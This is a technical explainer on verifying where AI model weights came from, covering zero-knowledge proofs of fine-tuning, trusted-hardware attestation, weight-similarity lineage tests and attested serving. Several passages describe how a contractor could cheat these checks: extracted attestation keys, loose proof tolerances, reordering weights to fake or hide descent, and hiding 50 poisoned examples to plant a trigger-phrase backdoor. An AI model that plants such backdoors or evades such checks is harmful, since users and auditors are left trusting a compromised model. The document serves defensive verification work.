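- the root of a Merkle tree with one leaf for each training example, covering the example's text, source, license and tags
- a digest of a manifest, which sets out the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, adapter size and rule for choosing examples.

The trainer then proves each training step separately. The proof shows that the numbers in the step satisfy a fixed list of equations, called a circuit. The step circuit checks that:

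1. every example in the batch is in the committed dataset
2. the frozen base weights match their published digests
3. the loss and gradients follow from those examples and the current weights
4. the optimizer's averages and the adapter's weights changed as the AdamW formulas require
5. settings such as the learning rate match the manifest.

The trainer can choose examples with a public random seed, so anyone can recompute which leaves it used. It can instead hide the choice and prove only that the examples were in the tree, which took 6.4% longer in the paper's tests.

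### How a verifier can check a sum without adding it up

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Most provers for large models check these sums with a method called sumcheck. The example below uses four numbers that the prover has already committed to:

```
Numbers:     f(0,0) = 3    f(0,1) = 1    f(1,0) = 4    f(1,1) = 2
As formula:  f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y
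Claim:       the four numbers add up to 10

Round 1:  the prover sends g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 4 + 2x
          the verifier checks g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10
          the verifier picks x = 5 at random, and g(5) = 14
Round 2:  the prover sends k(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y
          the verifier checks k(0) + k(1) = 8 + 6 = 14
          the verifier picks y = 7 at random, and k(7) = −6
End:      the prover opens its commitment at (5, 7), which must give −6
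```

A prover that claims a total of 11 has to send a false formula in the first round, such as 4 + 3x, which agrees with the true formula only at x = 0. If the verifier picks any other number, the prover has to defend another false claim in the second round, and so on until a check against the commitment shows that the claim is false. Real systems pick from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so it is practically impossible for a false claim to go undetected. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

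Functions such as softmax are awkward to write as sums and products, so the prover uses a public table of valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair in its computation appears in the table.

### Folding thousands of proofs into one

A run of 10,000 steps produces 10,000 proofs. At the 220 KB each that Akgül and colleagues report, they would fill 2.2 GB. To shrink this, the trainer proves that it has verified two proofs and that the first ends where the second begins:

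```
Proof 1:  the step from h₀ to h₁ was correct
Proof 2:  the step from h₁ to h₂ was correct
Folded:   valid proofs exist for h₀ to h₁ and for h₁ to h₂
```

The trainer then folds the folded proofs together in pairs, and about 14 rounds reduce 10,000 proofs to one. This took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The final proof for a whole run was 4.1 or 5.7 MB, depending on the proof system, and a laptop could check it in under 0.2 seconds.

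### A digest of the weights or of the history?

The value *h* that connects these proofs has two conflicting definitions in the paper. The first is hₜ = H(θₜ), where θₜ means all the model's weights at step *t*. The second is a hash chain:

```
hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)
```

Here Δₜ is the update to the adapter, ηₜ is the learning rate, and metaₜ includes the step number and a commitment to the batch. The chained value identifies a history of updates rather than a set of weights, so it would differ between two runs that reached identical weights with different learning rates. A single value can't identify both, because H(θₜ₊₁) would equal the chained hash only by an extremely unlikely coincidence.

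This matters when a company tries to match the proof to a file. The paper describes the final proof as leading from h₀ to h_T = H(θ_T), so a company with V1 would hash V1's weights and compare the hash with h_T. If h_T is instead the chained value, the comparison fails even for an honest V1, and the company can't compute the chained value without every update. It would know that somebody had trained a model correctly, but not that the training produced this file.

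The repair is to keep two values and have the step circuit check both:

```
Weights:  wₜ = H(H(base) ‖ H(adapterₜ))
History:  cₜ₊₁ = H(cₜ ‖ wₜ₊₁ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)
```

The base stays frozen, so the trainer computes H(base) once and rehashes only the small adapter at each step. R₁ would contain the last *w*, which a receiver can compare with the file, and the last *c*, which fixes the order and settings of the steps.

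Even then, the digests in the proof would differ from the SHA-256 digests in the record chain. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the trainer first converts the weights to a fixed number of decimal or binary places. Proof systems also tend to use special hash functions that need fewer equations. So the auditor would have to add a second commitment to R₀, computed from V0 in the proof system's format. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), commitments of one common type took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, committing to V0 would take one GPU about two and a half hours, and every later proof could reuse the commitment.

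### A tolerance larger than the step

Converting to whole numbers introduces rounding errors, and the tables for softmax are approximate. Akgül and colleagues therefore accept each new weight if it is within a tolerance of the value the formula gives. They set the tolerance to the sum of the limits on these two errors, and the default limit for softmax is 0.003.

Read literally, this would make the check almost useless. AdamW typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, which for adapters is often around 0.0001. A contractor who could add an error of 0.003 to every weight at every step could move the adapter's weights almost anywhere. The actual circuit is presumably stricter, because proofs failed when the researchers tested them with a higher learning rate or a changed optimizer setting. But the paper doesn't give a separate limit for the weights. It argues that nobody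 can exploit the tolerances because the circuit enforces them at every step, but thousands of small errors in the same direction could still add up.

### How far the proofs are from frontier scale

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used *zkLoRA*, which they later renamed VeriLoRA, to prove single adapter training steps for six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step used one training example and ran on one 80 GB GPU. The prover allocated 2.6 to 3.9 TB of memory in total over the step, but stayed within 80 GB by processing one layer at a time.

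Earlier systems could prove the training of much smaller models only. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves ordinary training steps in which every weight can change:

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million weights | 882 s | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s |
| zkLoRA | One adapter step on one example | 13 billion | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
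| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A whole run of adapter steps | Not stated | 17 to 31 s per step | 4.1 to 5.7 MB | Under 0.2 s |

Verifiable Fine-Tuning never names its base model, so its figures are hard to interpret. It reports a batch size of 64 examples, each with up to 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). If the 17 seconds cover a full batch, the prover handled up to 7,800 tokens a second.

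In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) timed zkLoRA's software at 8 tokens a second on a model with 7 billion weights. The almost thousandfold difference suggests a very small base model or a step that covered much less than a full batch.

In the same measurements, checking a zkLoRA proof took much longer than originally reported. With one example of 2,048 tokens, generating the proof took 253 seconds and checking it took another 40. Xia and colleagues list the proving time as about 11,000 times that of an ordinary training step, which looks too high because it implies that the ordinary step took 0.023 seconds. Such a step needs about 57 trillion operations, which would take their GPU at least 0.18 seconds at peak speed. The factor of about 1,000 that they give elsewhere in the paper is more plausible.

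At 253 seconds per example, proving an adapter trained on 10,000 examples would take one GPU 29 days. Several GPUs could share the work, so a determined contractor could do it. V1 is harder because it has ten times as many weights and the fine-tuning changed all of them. None of these systems has proved full fine-tuning of a model anywhere near that size.

Proving how V0 was trained is far from practical. If the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At zkLoRA's rate, proving them would take one GPU almost 900,000 years. The record chain doesn't need this proof, because the auditor's record fixes V0 as the starting point. But a developer who later put V1 through a long reinforcement learning run would face a similar problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the field as still formalizing and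 prototyping such proofs.

To reduce the computation needed for proofs, Xia and colleagues suggest that a trainer could commit to its intermediate states during training and later prove only a random sample of steps. Like sampled re-execution, this would catch widespread cheating but could easily miss a single false step.

In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them, without proving anything about the training. Because the texts come after the commitment, the trainer can't tune the model to them. The researchers estimate the proving time at 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, by adding up benchmarks of the separate operations. The scheme would let an auditor test private weights, but the unrelated model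 X might score as well as V1, so the result isn't evidence of descent.

A proof also depends on software that checks the right statement. Xia and colleagues tested the public code of zkLLM, which proves a model's answers, and found that verification still passed after they changed the weights. The code never tied the weights' values to the claim. If a training prover had the same mistake, a contractor could start from X and still produce a proof that passes verification.

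### Remote attestation, step by step

Trusted hardware avoids almost all of this computation. The contractor runs the training normally, but in a protected part of the machine (an enclave) that the operating system and the machine's administrators can't read or alter. Remote attestation is how the hardware convinces somebody elsewhere that a particular program is running there:

1. The developer and the contractor agree on a training program. The developer calculates the digest that the hardware should report for it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists an open-source tool for this.
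2. The contractor starts the program in the enclave, and the hardware hashes the program and its initial setup. The result is called a measurement.
3. The program creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the enclave.
4. The developer sends a random number as a challenge, so that the contractor can't replay an old attestation.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the program's public key and the random number. It signs with a key tied to that chip, for which the manufacturer has issued a certificate.
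6. The developer checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the expected digest.

The developer can attribute anything signed with the program's key to the agreed program, as long as the hardware has kept that key secret.

The attestation described so far covers only the program. To show which model went in and which came out, the program has to hash the files itself and sign the digests.

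### Atlas: a signed record of every transformation

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built this into a system for whole training pipelines at Intel Labs. It is the project that OpenSSF's provenance group hopes to extend. Applied to the contractor's fine-tuning, it would work like this:

```
Input:   hash V0 and the refusal examples; verify their attestations
Train:   fine-tune V0 inside the enclave
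Output:  hash V1
Sign:    A₁ = signed [H(V0), H(examples), H(V1), settings, measurement,
                      digests of the inputs' attestations]
```

A₁ resembles a checkpoint record, but the program fills in the fields instead of the contractor's staff. It computes H(V0) from the file it loads, so the developer can no longer write a true digest next to an unrelated model. If the contractor loads the unrelated model X, A₁ will contain H(X), and the link to the audited ancestor will fail.

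The attestations go into a transparency log, which in the prototype is an extended version of Sigstore's. A verifier checks them much like a record chain, going as far back as its own policy requires, and also confirms that the right program ran on genuine trusted hardware. The prototype stores its records in C2PA, a format that news and camera companies use to track edits to photos and videos.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT (an early, small language model) and a model that ranks search results, with base models of about 2 billion weights. In results they call preliminary, Atlas added less than 8% to the training time, mostly for generating the records. They also cite Chrapek and others, who had earlier fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in two of Intel's protected environments with less than 10% overhead.

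GPUs are the main obstacle for a model like V1. Atlas protects the computation on the CPU and the data moving between CPU and GPU, but leaves full GPU attestation to future technology. If an unprotected GPU did the training, the program in the enclave would sign a result it had not computed. GPUs with protected modes are beginning to appear, but a large model needs many of them across several machines, which Atlas also doesn't yet support. AFTUNE avoids the problem by training outside trusted hardware.

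### When the attacker owns the machine

Atlas's threat model includes dishonest cloud providers and their staff. It assumes that the hardware works correctly and has no known vulnerabilities, and that the party running the transparency log can be trusted. It excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing or memory traffic. It also excludes physical attacks, which is awkward because a cloud provider's staff are among the few people who can open the machine.

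Researchers have since shown that this assumption can fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical attacks disclosed in 2025 that let someone with physical access extract secrets from current trusted hardware. A full fix requires changes to the processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract a root attestation secret from one generation of AMD server processors. It also notes that AMD has selectively introduced mitigations for some aspects of the attacks on memory.

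Someone who extracts an attestation key can sign a statement about a program that never ran. With the key, the contractor could train X on an ordinary computer and then falsely attest in A₁ that the agreed program turned V0 into X. A verifier could not distinguish this A₁ from an honest one.

So the machine's location matters. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centers are harder to attack physically. If the contractor rents a server in one, it probably can't tamper with the hardware, but the developer then has to trust the data center's staff. If the contractor trains on a machine in its own office, the attestation gives the developer much less assurance beyond the contractor's word. An attestation normally identifies the chip but not its location, so the developer would need separate evidence of where it is.

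An attestation can also become doubtful years after the contractor signed R₁, if somebody publishes a new attack on that type of chip while the record is still needed. A time-stamp from before the publication helps a little, though an attacker could have found the weakness earlier.

### Choosing between them

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The cryptography and the software that defines the checks | The chipmaker, the hardware, the training program and everyone with access to the machine |
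| Cost | Roughly 1,000 times an ordinary adapter step | Less than 10% extra in the tests above |
| Scale so far | Single adapter steps on models with 13 billion weights | Complete fine-tuning of fairly small models |
| What would let a false record pass | A mistake in the circuit or a tolerance that is too loose | An extracted key or an unprotected GPU |

For most companies, trusted hardware is the only affordable choice today. A zero-knowledge proof makes sense when the contractor owns the machine, the adapter is small, and a false record would do serious harm. Akgül and colleagues combined the two, using an enclave to select examples and enforce the settings, and proofs for the arithmetic. The enclave added only 3 to 6% to the running time.

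### A correct procedure can still produce a harmful model

Neither method would detect a backdoor in the declared examples, and nor would re-execution. Suppose the contractor hides 50 poisoned examples among its refusals, so that V1 answers dangerous requests whenever they contain a certain phrase. If the contractor trains exactly as declared, the proof still verifies and the trusted hardware still signs the run.

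Privacy makes poisoned examples harder to find, because nobody outside the contractor reads the data. Akgül and colleagues let the trainer prove that it kept to limits on certain kinds of data, such as a maximum share of medical examples. They report no violations in any run. But the proof relies on tags chosen by the contractor, so a poisoned example tagged "general" counts as general.

The contractor could also cheat without poisoning anything. It could train 100 adapters with different random seeds, pick the one that behaves worst on some unusual type of request, and then publish its commitments and prove that run. Recording the commitments before training doesn't stop this, because the contractor can do its trial runs first. The developer could prevent it by choosing the seed after the contractor has committed to the data and the program.

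Both methods could include some tests of the data or the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer proves that its committed weights came from its committed data, and auditors can then request further computations. Liang and colleagues say ZkAudit's uses include checking for particular training examples and for fairness. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that future versions of Atlas could attach measurements of a model's resistance to backdoors. All these tests require somebody to know what to test for, and the contractor would leave a hidden trigger phrase out of the declaration.

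## Testing descent from the weights themselves

Suppose the developer signs a record that says V2 is a patched V1. An auditor with both files cannot tell from their digests whether the record is true, but can often tell by comparing the weights. Training starts from random numbers and changes them gradually, so a fine-tuned model keeps much of its ancestor's pattern. The unrelated model X started from different random numbers, so its weights should look nothing like V1's.

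Researchers in this area call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they then learned from the same data. A student model distilled into new random weights is therefore independent of its teacher.

Most of the research is about theft, where a company copies an open model, claims to have trained its own from scratch, and hopes that a test will find no relationship. A developer who passes off X as V2 wants the test to find a relationship, so a test that detects the first kind of cheating can still miss the second.

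### Measuring similarity directly

The simplest method treats the weights of each of the two models as one long vector and computes the cosine similarity between the vectors. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are random and unrelated. This works well on models that nobody has disguised.

Disguising a model is easy, however. Each layer of a language model contains a block with thousands of hidden units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. If a thief swaps two units along with all their weights, the model gives exactly the same answers, but the weights are in different places. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of fine-tuned models from four public families. Cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal each time.

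Even without a disguise, a similarity figure means little until somebody measures what unrelated models score.

### The dispute over Solar Open

On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Upstage's model Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government project that required models trained from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights.

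These weights are scale factors that keep signals within a workable range. They are mostly positive, and lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even when their patterns are opposite:

```
a = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1)        b = (1.1, 1.0, 0.9)
Cosine similarity:                            0.99
Correlation (after subtracting each mean):   −1
```

Upstage held a public briefing the next day. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints and explained that LayerNorm weights look alike in independent models. Kim also said that these weights made up about 0.0004% of the model, and that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because comparing LayerNorm weights doesn't show whether the other weights differ. Kim's other evidence was that only 41% of Solar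 Open's vocabulary overlapped with the other model's. This is weak evidence too, since a company can put a new vocabulary on copied weights.

Ko apologized on 3 January. Sionic AI also published a re-analysis, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which added the missing controls:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
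| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Microsoft's independent Phi model resembled GLM more than Solar Open did by the original measure. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to determine whether one model descends from another, and recommended stronger tests. Upstage's training history and the failure of the original evidence ended the dispute without a published test of the whole model, though anyone could have run one because Solar Open and GLM were both on Hugging Face.

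An earlier accusation against Huawei had a similar weakness. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the attention weights spread in each layer. The layer-by-layer pattern in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had an average correlation of 0.927 with that in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, but the comparison covered only twelve models, too few to estimate reliably how often independent models would score as high as 0.927. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei's laboratory denied the claim and said it had developed the model independently.

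### A test with a known false-positive rate

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to get a baseline from the two models themselves. Hidden units have no natural order when training starts, and ordinary training treats them all alike, so V1's units could equally well have ended up in any other order. If V2 is independent of V1, it should resemble V1 no more in V1's actual order than in a shuffled one:

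```
1.  Measure the similarity of V1 and V2.
2.  Shuffle V1's hidden units and measure again. Do this 99 times.
3.  p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / 100
```

An auditor who links two models whenever *p* is 0.01 or lower will wrongly link 1% of independent pairs, whatever data the models learned from.

That error rate would be too high for searching a hub with two million models, and 99 shuffles can never give a *p* below 0.01. The researchers devised a faster test, which pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit once. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In independent models, the pairing is random. Each layer of the smallest Llama 2 model has 11,008 hidden units, so even modest agreement between the two orders would be very unlikely by chance. The test then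 combines the results from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, *p* was too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. As a control, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the tests did not link them.

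A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the copied model's hidden units, but a second version withstands shuffling. In Llama-style models, two matrices feed each hidden unit. The test pairs the two models' units using signals from the first matrix, pairs them again using signals from the second, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect their agreement. This version has no exact guarantee, but its results on 141 independent pairs behaved like proper *p*-values. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained any one of a model's 32 blocks from scratch.

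A record chain faces the opposite kind of cheating, in which a developer fakes descent. The developer can pair X's hidden units with V1's, then reorder X's units so that each has the same position as its partner in V1. X's answers don't change, but the first version of the test now shows an overwhelming link to V1. The *p*-value alone isn't enough, because the guarantee doesn't apply when the developer has used V1 to choose the order.

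The developer can also defeat the second version with a more elaborate reordering. That version scores how close together a unit's two partners are, so the developer can place the partners side by side. Counting the units that get exactly the same partner both times would fix this, because reordering cannot change the count.

The developer could also copy one layer of V1 into X. The combined *p*-value would be tiny, even though nearly all of X was unrelated to V1. An auditor should therefore test each layer separately, as Zhu and colleagues did to work out which layers Meta had kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

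### How *Training Leaves Traces* scores a pair

Thakur and Khoury's method, published in August 2026, measures how similar two models are in a way that ignores the order of their hidden units. It takes the matrix that feeds the hidden units in each block, W_in, and the matrix that carries their output onward, W_out:

```
1.  Multiply them:                M = W_out × W_in
2.  Remove the shared part:       E = M − (trace of M ÷ d) × I
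3.  Scale E to length 1. This is the block's signature.
4.  Pair the blocks of the two models so that their signatures agree best.
5.  Score = average cosine similarity of the paired signatures
```

Here *d* is the number of rows in M, the trace is the sum of M's diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small example with two hidden units shows why shuffling has no effect:

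```
Original:        W_in = [1 2]    W_out = [0 1]    M = [3 4]
                        [3 4]            [2 1]        [5 8]

Units swapped:   W_in = [3 4]    W_out = [1 0]    M = [3 4]
                        [1 2]            [1 2]        [5 8]

Shared part removed (trace 11, d = 2):   E = [−2.5  4 ]

[ 5   2.5]
```

Step 2 is necessary because training gives every model of this type a similar component along the diagonal. In one experiment, a test based on that component alone did worse than guessing. Removing the component cut the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

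To set a threshold, the verifier scores the reference model against several models known to be independent. A suspect counts as related if it scores higher than all of them. The main language-model experiment used small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights:

| Compared with the original | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 0.998 | 0.996 |
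| Fine-tuned | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 30 to 70% of the weights removed | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The highest score for an unrelated model was 0.004, so the test separated all 45 pairs correctly. It also separated 52 pairs of even smaller networks. Among public models, Llama 2 scored 0.995 against its chat version, 0.996 against Vicuna and 0.336 against Code Llama, which had much more additional training. The text gives scores below 0.00005 for all seven independent models, but the results table gives 0.0004 for one of them, which is still far below Code Llama's score.

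With only seven independent models, the real error rate is hard to know, and the method's formal *p*-value cannot be lower than one in eight. *Training Leaves Traces* also reports a signal in six families of language models, but that result concerns whether the method can match W_in to W_out within a single model. All the lineage scores it lists for public models come from comparisons with Llama 2.

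### Deliberate disguises

The method made no errors when Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units. On the smallest networks, it also made none when they multiplied a unit's incoming weights by some factor and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. Cosine similarity did much worse when they combined the two changes. Another method, which first realigns the hidden units, performed as well as the first but took 388 milliseconds per pair of GPT-2-style models instead of 5.

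A thief willing to damage the model slightly has more options. In a test on a small network, Thakur and Khoury searched for changes that lowered the score while preserving the network's outputs. Lowering the score to that of an independent model raised the network's error by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. A 1.5% increase is a small loss for a thief trying to hide the theft, though the result may not carry over to large language models.

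A thief may also be able to destroy the signatures without changing the model's outputs, by rotating the signal that passes between blocks. Thakur and Khoury argue that this rotation would change the outputs of models such as Llama, because each normalization layer multiplies every part of the signal by its own scale factor. But a thief can first multiply those factors into the next matrix and set them all to 1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. In Llama's design, the rotation then doesn't change them either. Zhu and colleagues' second test should still work, since it compares the signals reaching the hidden units, which the rotation doesn't affect.

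Ordinary development can also weaken the evidence. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Llama 2 with its descendants and found that extensive fine-tuning clearly lowered scores on two older weight-based measures. Pruning that removed whole structures reduced one score almost to zero and left the other below 0.58. The score from the paper's own method stayed close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models.

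### Which model came first

All these scores are the same in both directions, so they can't show whether V1 came from V0 or V0 from V1. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen use a second clue. They found that general training increases the number of extreme weights in a model, while specialized fine-tuning reduces it. They measure this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the average:

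```
kurtosis = average of (w − mean)⁴ ÷ (average of (w − mean)²)²
```

The MoTHer method first groups models whose weights are close together. Within each group, it looks for the family tree with the smallest total distance between parents and children, adding a penalty to the total for each link that the kurtosis contradicts.

MoTHer got between 83% and 100% of the links right on sets of 105 image models from five families, depending on how the researchers had fine-tuned the models. It got 79% right on a deeper tree of 121 models. It made one mistake on five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, listing version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two were siblings.

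MoTHer requires the number of model families and whether each model had general or specialized training. If the training type is wrong, the method confuses parent with child. It also assumes that each model has one parent, so it can't properly represent the merged model M. An uploader could probably fake the direction of descent, because rescaling hidden units can create extreme weights without changing the model's outputs.

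Adapters leave a more specific trace. A rank-8 LoRA can change each weight matrix only by a matrix of rank 8 or less, so every row of the change is a combination of the same eight rows. If R₁ declares such an adapter, the auditor can subtract V0 from V1 and check the rank of each difference, allowing for rounding. A higher rank would show that the contractor did something other than what R₁ declares. Two models that each add a rank-8 adapter to V0 can differ by up to rank 16, so the test can also help distinguish a parent from a sibling.

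### When only the outputs are available

Anyone without the weights has to compare the models' answers, which is less reliable. Zhu and colleagues found that two independent models' predictions were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also describes inferring lineage from outputs alone as still difficult.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes LLMPrint, which tests descent by searching for prompts that make a base model consistently prefer one token to another. A descendant should share many of these preferences. LLMPrint outperformed three earlier methods in tests on five base models and around 700 suspects. It sets its threshold using models known not to descend from the base, so its false-positive rate depends on how well those models represent the ones it is later used to test.

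*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers an exact test instead. Language models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on, and the test relies on this pattern. If the developer shuffled its training data, a suspect model whose memory of that data follows the training order is unlikely to be independent. The tester needs the original training data, which many developers won't share, and either a lot of text from the suspect model or the resources to retrain several models.

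### Cisco's toolkit

Cisco, the networking company, released its free Model Provenance Kit in 2026. The kit first compares two models' architectures, then combines five measurements of their weights into a score:

- the relationships between the vectors that represent different tokens
- the lengths of those vectors
- the weights of the normalization layers
- how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer
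- the cosine similarity of a sample of the weights themselves.

It also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score because many independent models share one. The third measurement uses the kind of weights that misled Sionic AI, so it isn't sufficient without the other four.

With a threshold of 0.70, the kit misclassified 4 of 111 test pairs. Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model half as wide. This suggests Cisco, unlike Thakur and Khoury, counts some distilled models as related.

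The first stage could be a problem for record chains because, according to Cisco, the kit can confidently classify two models with identical architecture specifications as related without loading their weights. But Cisco also acknowledges that independent models can share an architecture, and the kit is supposed to examine the weights in ambiguous cases. X has the same architecture as V1, so an auditor should make sure the kit runs the second stage.

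The kit can also search for a model's closest known relatives. Its initial database covers about 150 base models, with 135 million to over 70 billion weights, from more than 45 families and 20 publishers. A company with a model of unknown origin might learn that the model belongs to the Llama family. The search can't identify V1 as the parent if only V0 is in the database, and it can't find a private base model that nobody has added.

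### What a match leaves open

Suppose V2 scores 0.99 against V0. That is good evidence that they belong to the same family, but the score could be just as high if:

- the contractor had started from an unaudited checkpoint saved a day before V0
- the contractor had added 50 poisoned examples to the declared data
- the hub had sent V1 and labeled it V2.

Different organizations fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna on different data, yet the two models' scores against Llama 2 differ by only 0.001. Nobody could work out from those scores what either organization did. If a model has several possible parents, comparing distances may help the auditor narrow the choice, but MoTHer's mistake with Stable Diffusion shows that the nearest model isn't always the parent.

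An auditor can learn more from a failed match. A developer who really patched V1 has no reason to disguise the result, and a small patch should leave the score close to 1. If V2 scores about 0, the record is almost certainly false. The conclusion is weaker after heavy pruning or very long training, which can reduce the score of a genuine descendant.

The test requires the weights of both models, not just the digests in a record chain, so the developer would have to keep V1's 140 GB of weights after releasing V2. A developer with private weights could let the auditor run the comparison on the developer's machines. The auditor would also need to hash the weight files on those machines to confirm that they match the digests in R₁ and R₂.

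## Whether the model that answers is the checkpoint in the chain

An auditor who hashes the weight files on the developer's machines learns which checkpoint those machines store. But customers' questions may go to other machines, or to the same machines after someone has loaded a different file. A hospital that uses V3 through an API therefore needs evidence that connects the digest in R₃ to the model that answers its questions.

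### Checking the weights as the server reads them

A server can hash V3 when it starts and stop if the digest doesn't match R₃. This protects an honest provider from a corrupted file. But customers can't see the check, so a dishonest provider could leave it out. Trusted hardware can show customers which software the server runs, but it normally measures only what is present at startup, before the server loads the weights.

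Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models on trusted hardware, addresses this with a tool called Modelwrap:

1. Modelwrap packs the model's files into a read-only disk image and builds a hash tree over blocks of 4 KB.
2. The root of the tree goes into the operating system's startup settings, which the hardware measures.
3. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system hashes it and checks it against the root.
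4. If the check fails, the server gets an error instead of the block.

A 140 GB checkpoint has about 34 million such blocks, and their digests take up 1.1 GB, which matches Tinfoil's figure of 0.8% extra storage. The checks make loading from a fast drive take about 80% longer, so a 28-second load would take around 50 seconds. They stop once the weights are in GPU memory, so the model then runs at full speed, but nothing would detect a change to the copy in memory.

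Checking every read is safer than checking a signature once, because whoever controls the physical machine could alter the disk after a single check.

The root depends on how Modelwrap packs the files, so it won't match the SHA-256 digests in R₃. Somebody who has V3 needs to run Modelwrap on it and add the root to the record. Anyone can do this for a public model. If the weights are private, customers can see that the root stays the same from day to day, but they need an auditor to confirm which checkpoint it represents.

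### Connecting the customer to the attested machine

With the root in R₃, the hospital could check the server like this:

```
Start:   the server boots with root r in its settings and creates a key pair
Ask:     the hospital sends a new random number c
Answer:  the hardware signs [measurement, public key, c]
Check:   the signature verifies, c is the number just sent, and the
         measurement matches approved software with the root r from R₃
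Send:    the hospital encrypts its question so that only the holder of
         the matching private key can read it
```

The last step prevents a provider from keeping one machine running the approved software to answer challenges while sending all the questions to a cheaper model elsewhere. If that machine never releases its private key, the cheaper model can't read the questions. Somebody also has to inspect the approved software to check that it doesn't forward them.

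*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that encrypts requests to an attested key in this way, using Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. In tests with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the time the prototype added to each request was less than 10% of the GPU's computing time, not counting any slowdown from the trusted hardware itself. The prototype keeps the added time low by caching attestations. If many customers share a cached attestation, it can't contain a random number from each of them, so they have to rely on its expiry time instead.

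### Do public logs cover the weights?

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, promised to put measurements of all its server code in a transparency log and to publish the software for inspection. An iPhone sends its request only to servers whose attested software appears in the log.

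That promise covers code. Apple protects its model files from alteration in the same way as its code, but it does not promise in the post to log their digests or publish the weights. Apple's main aim is privacy, and a different model could keep requests just as private.

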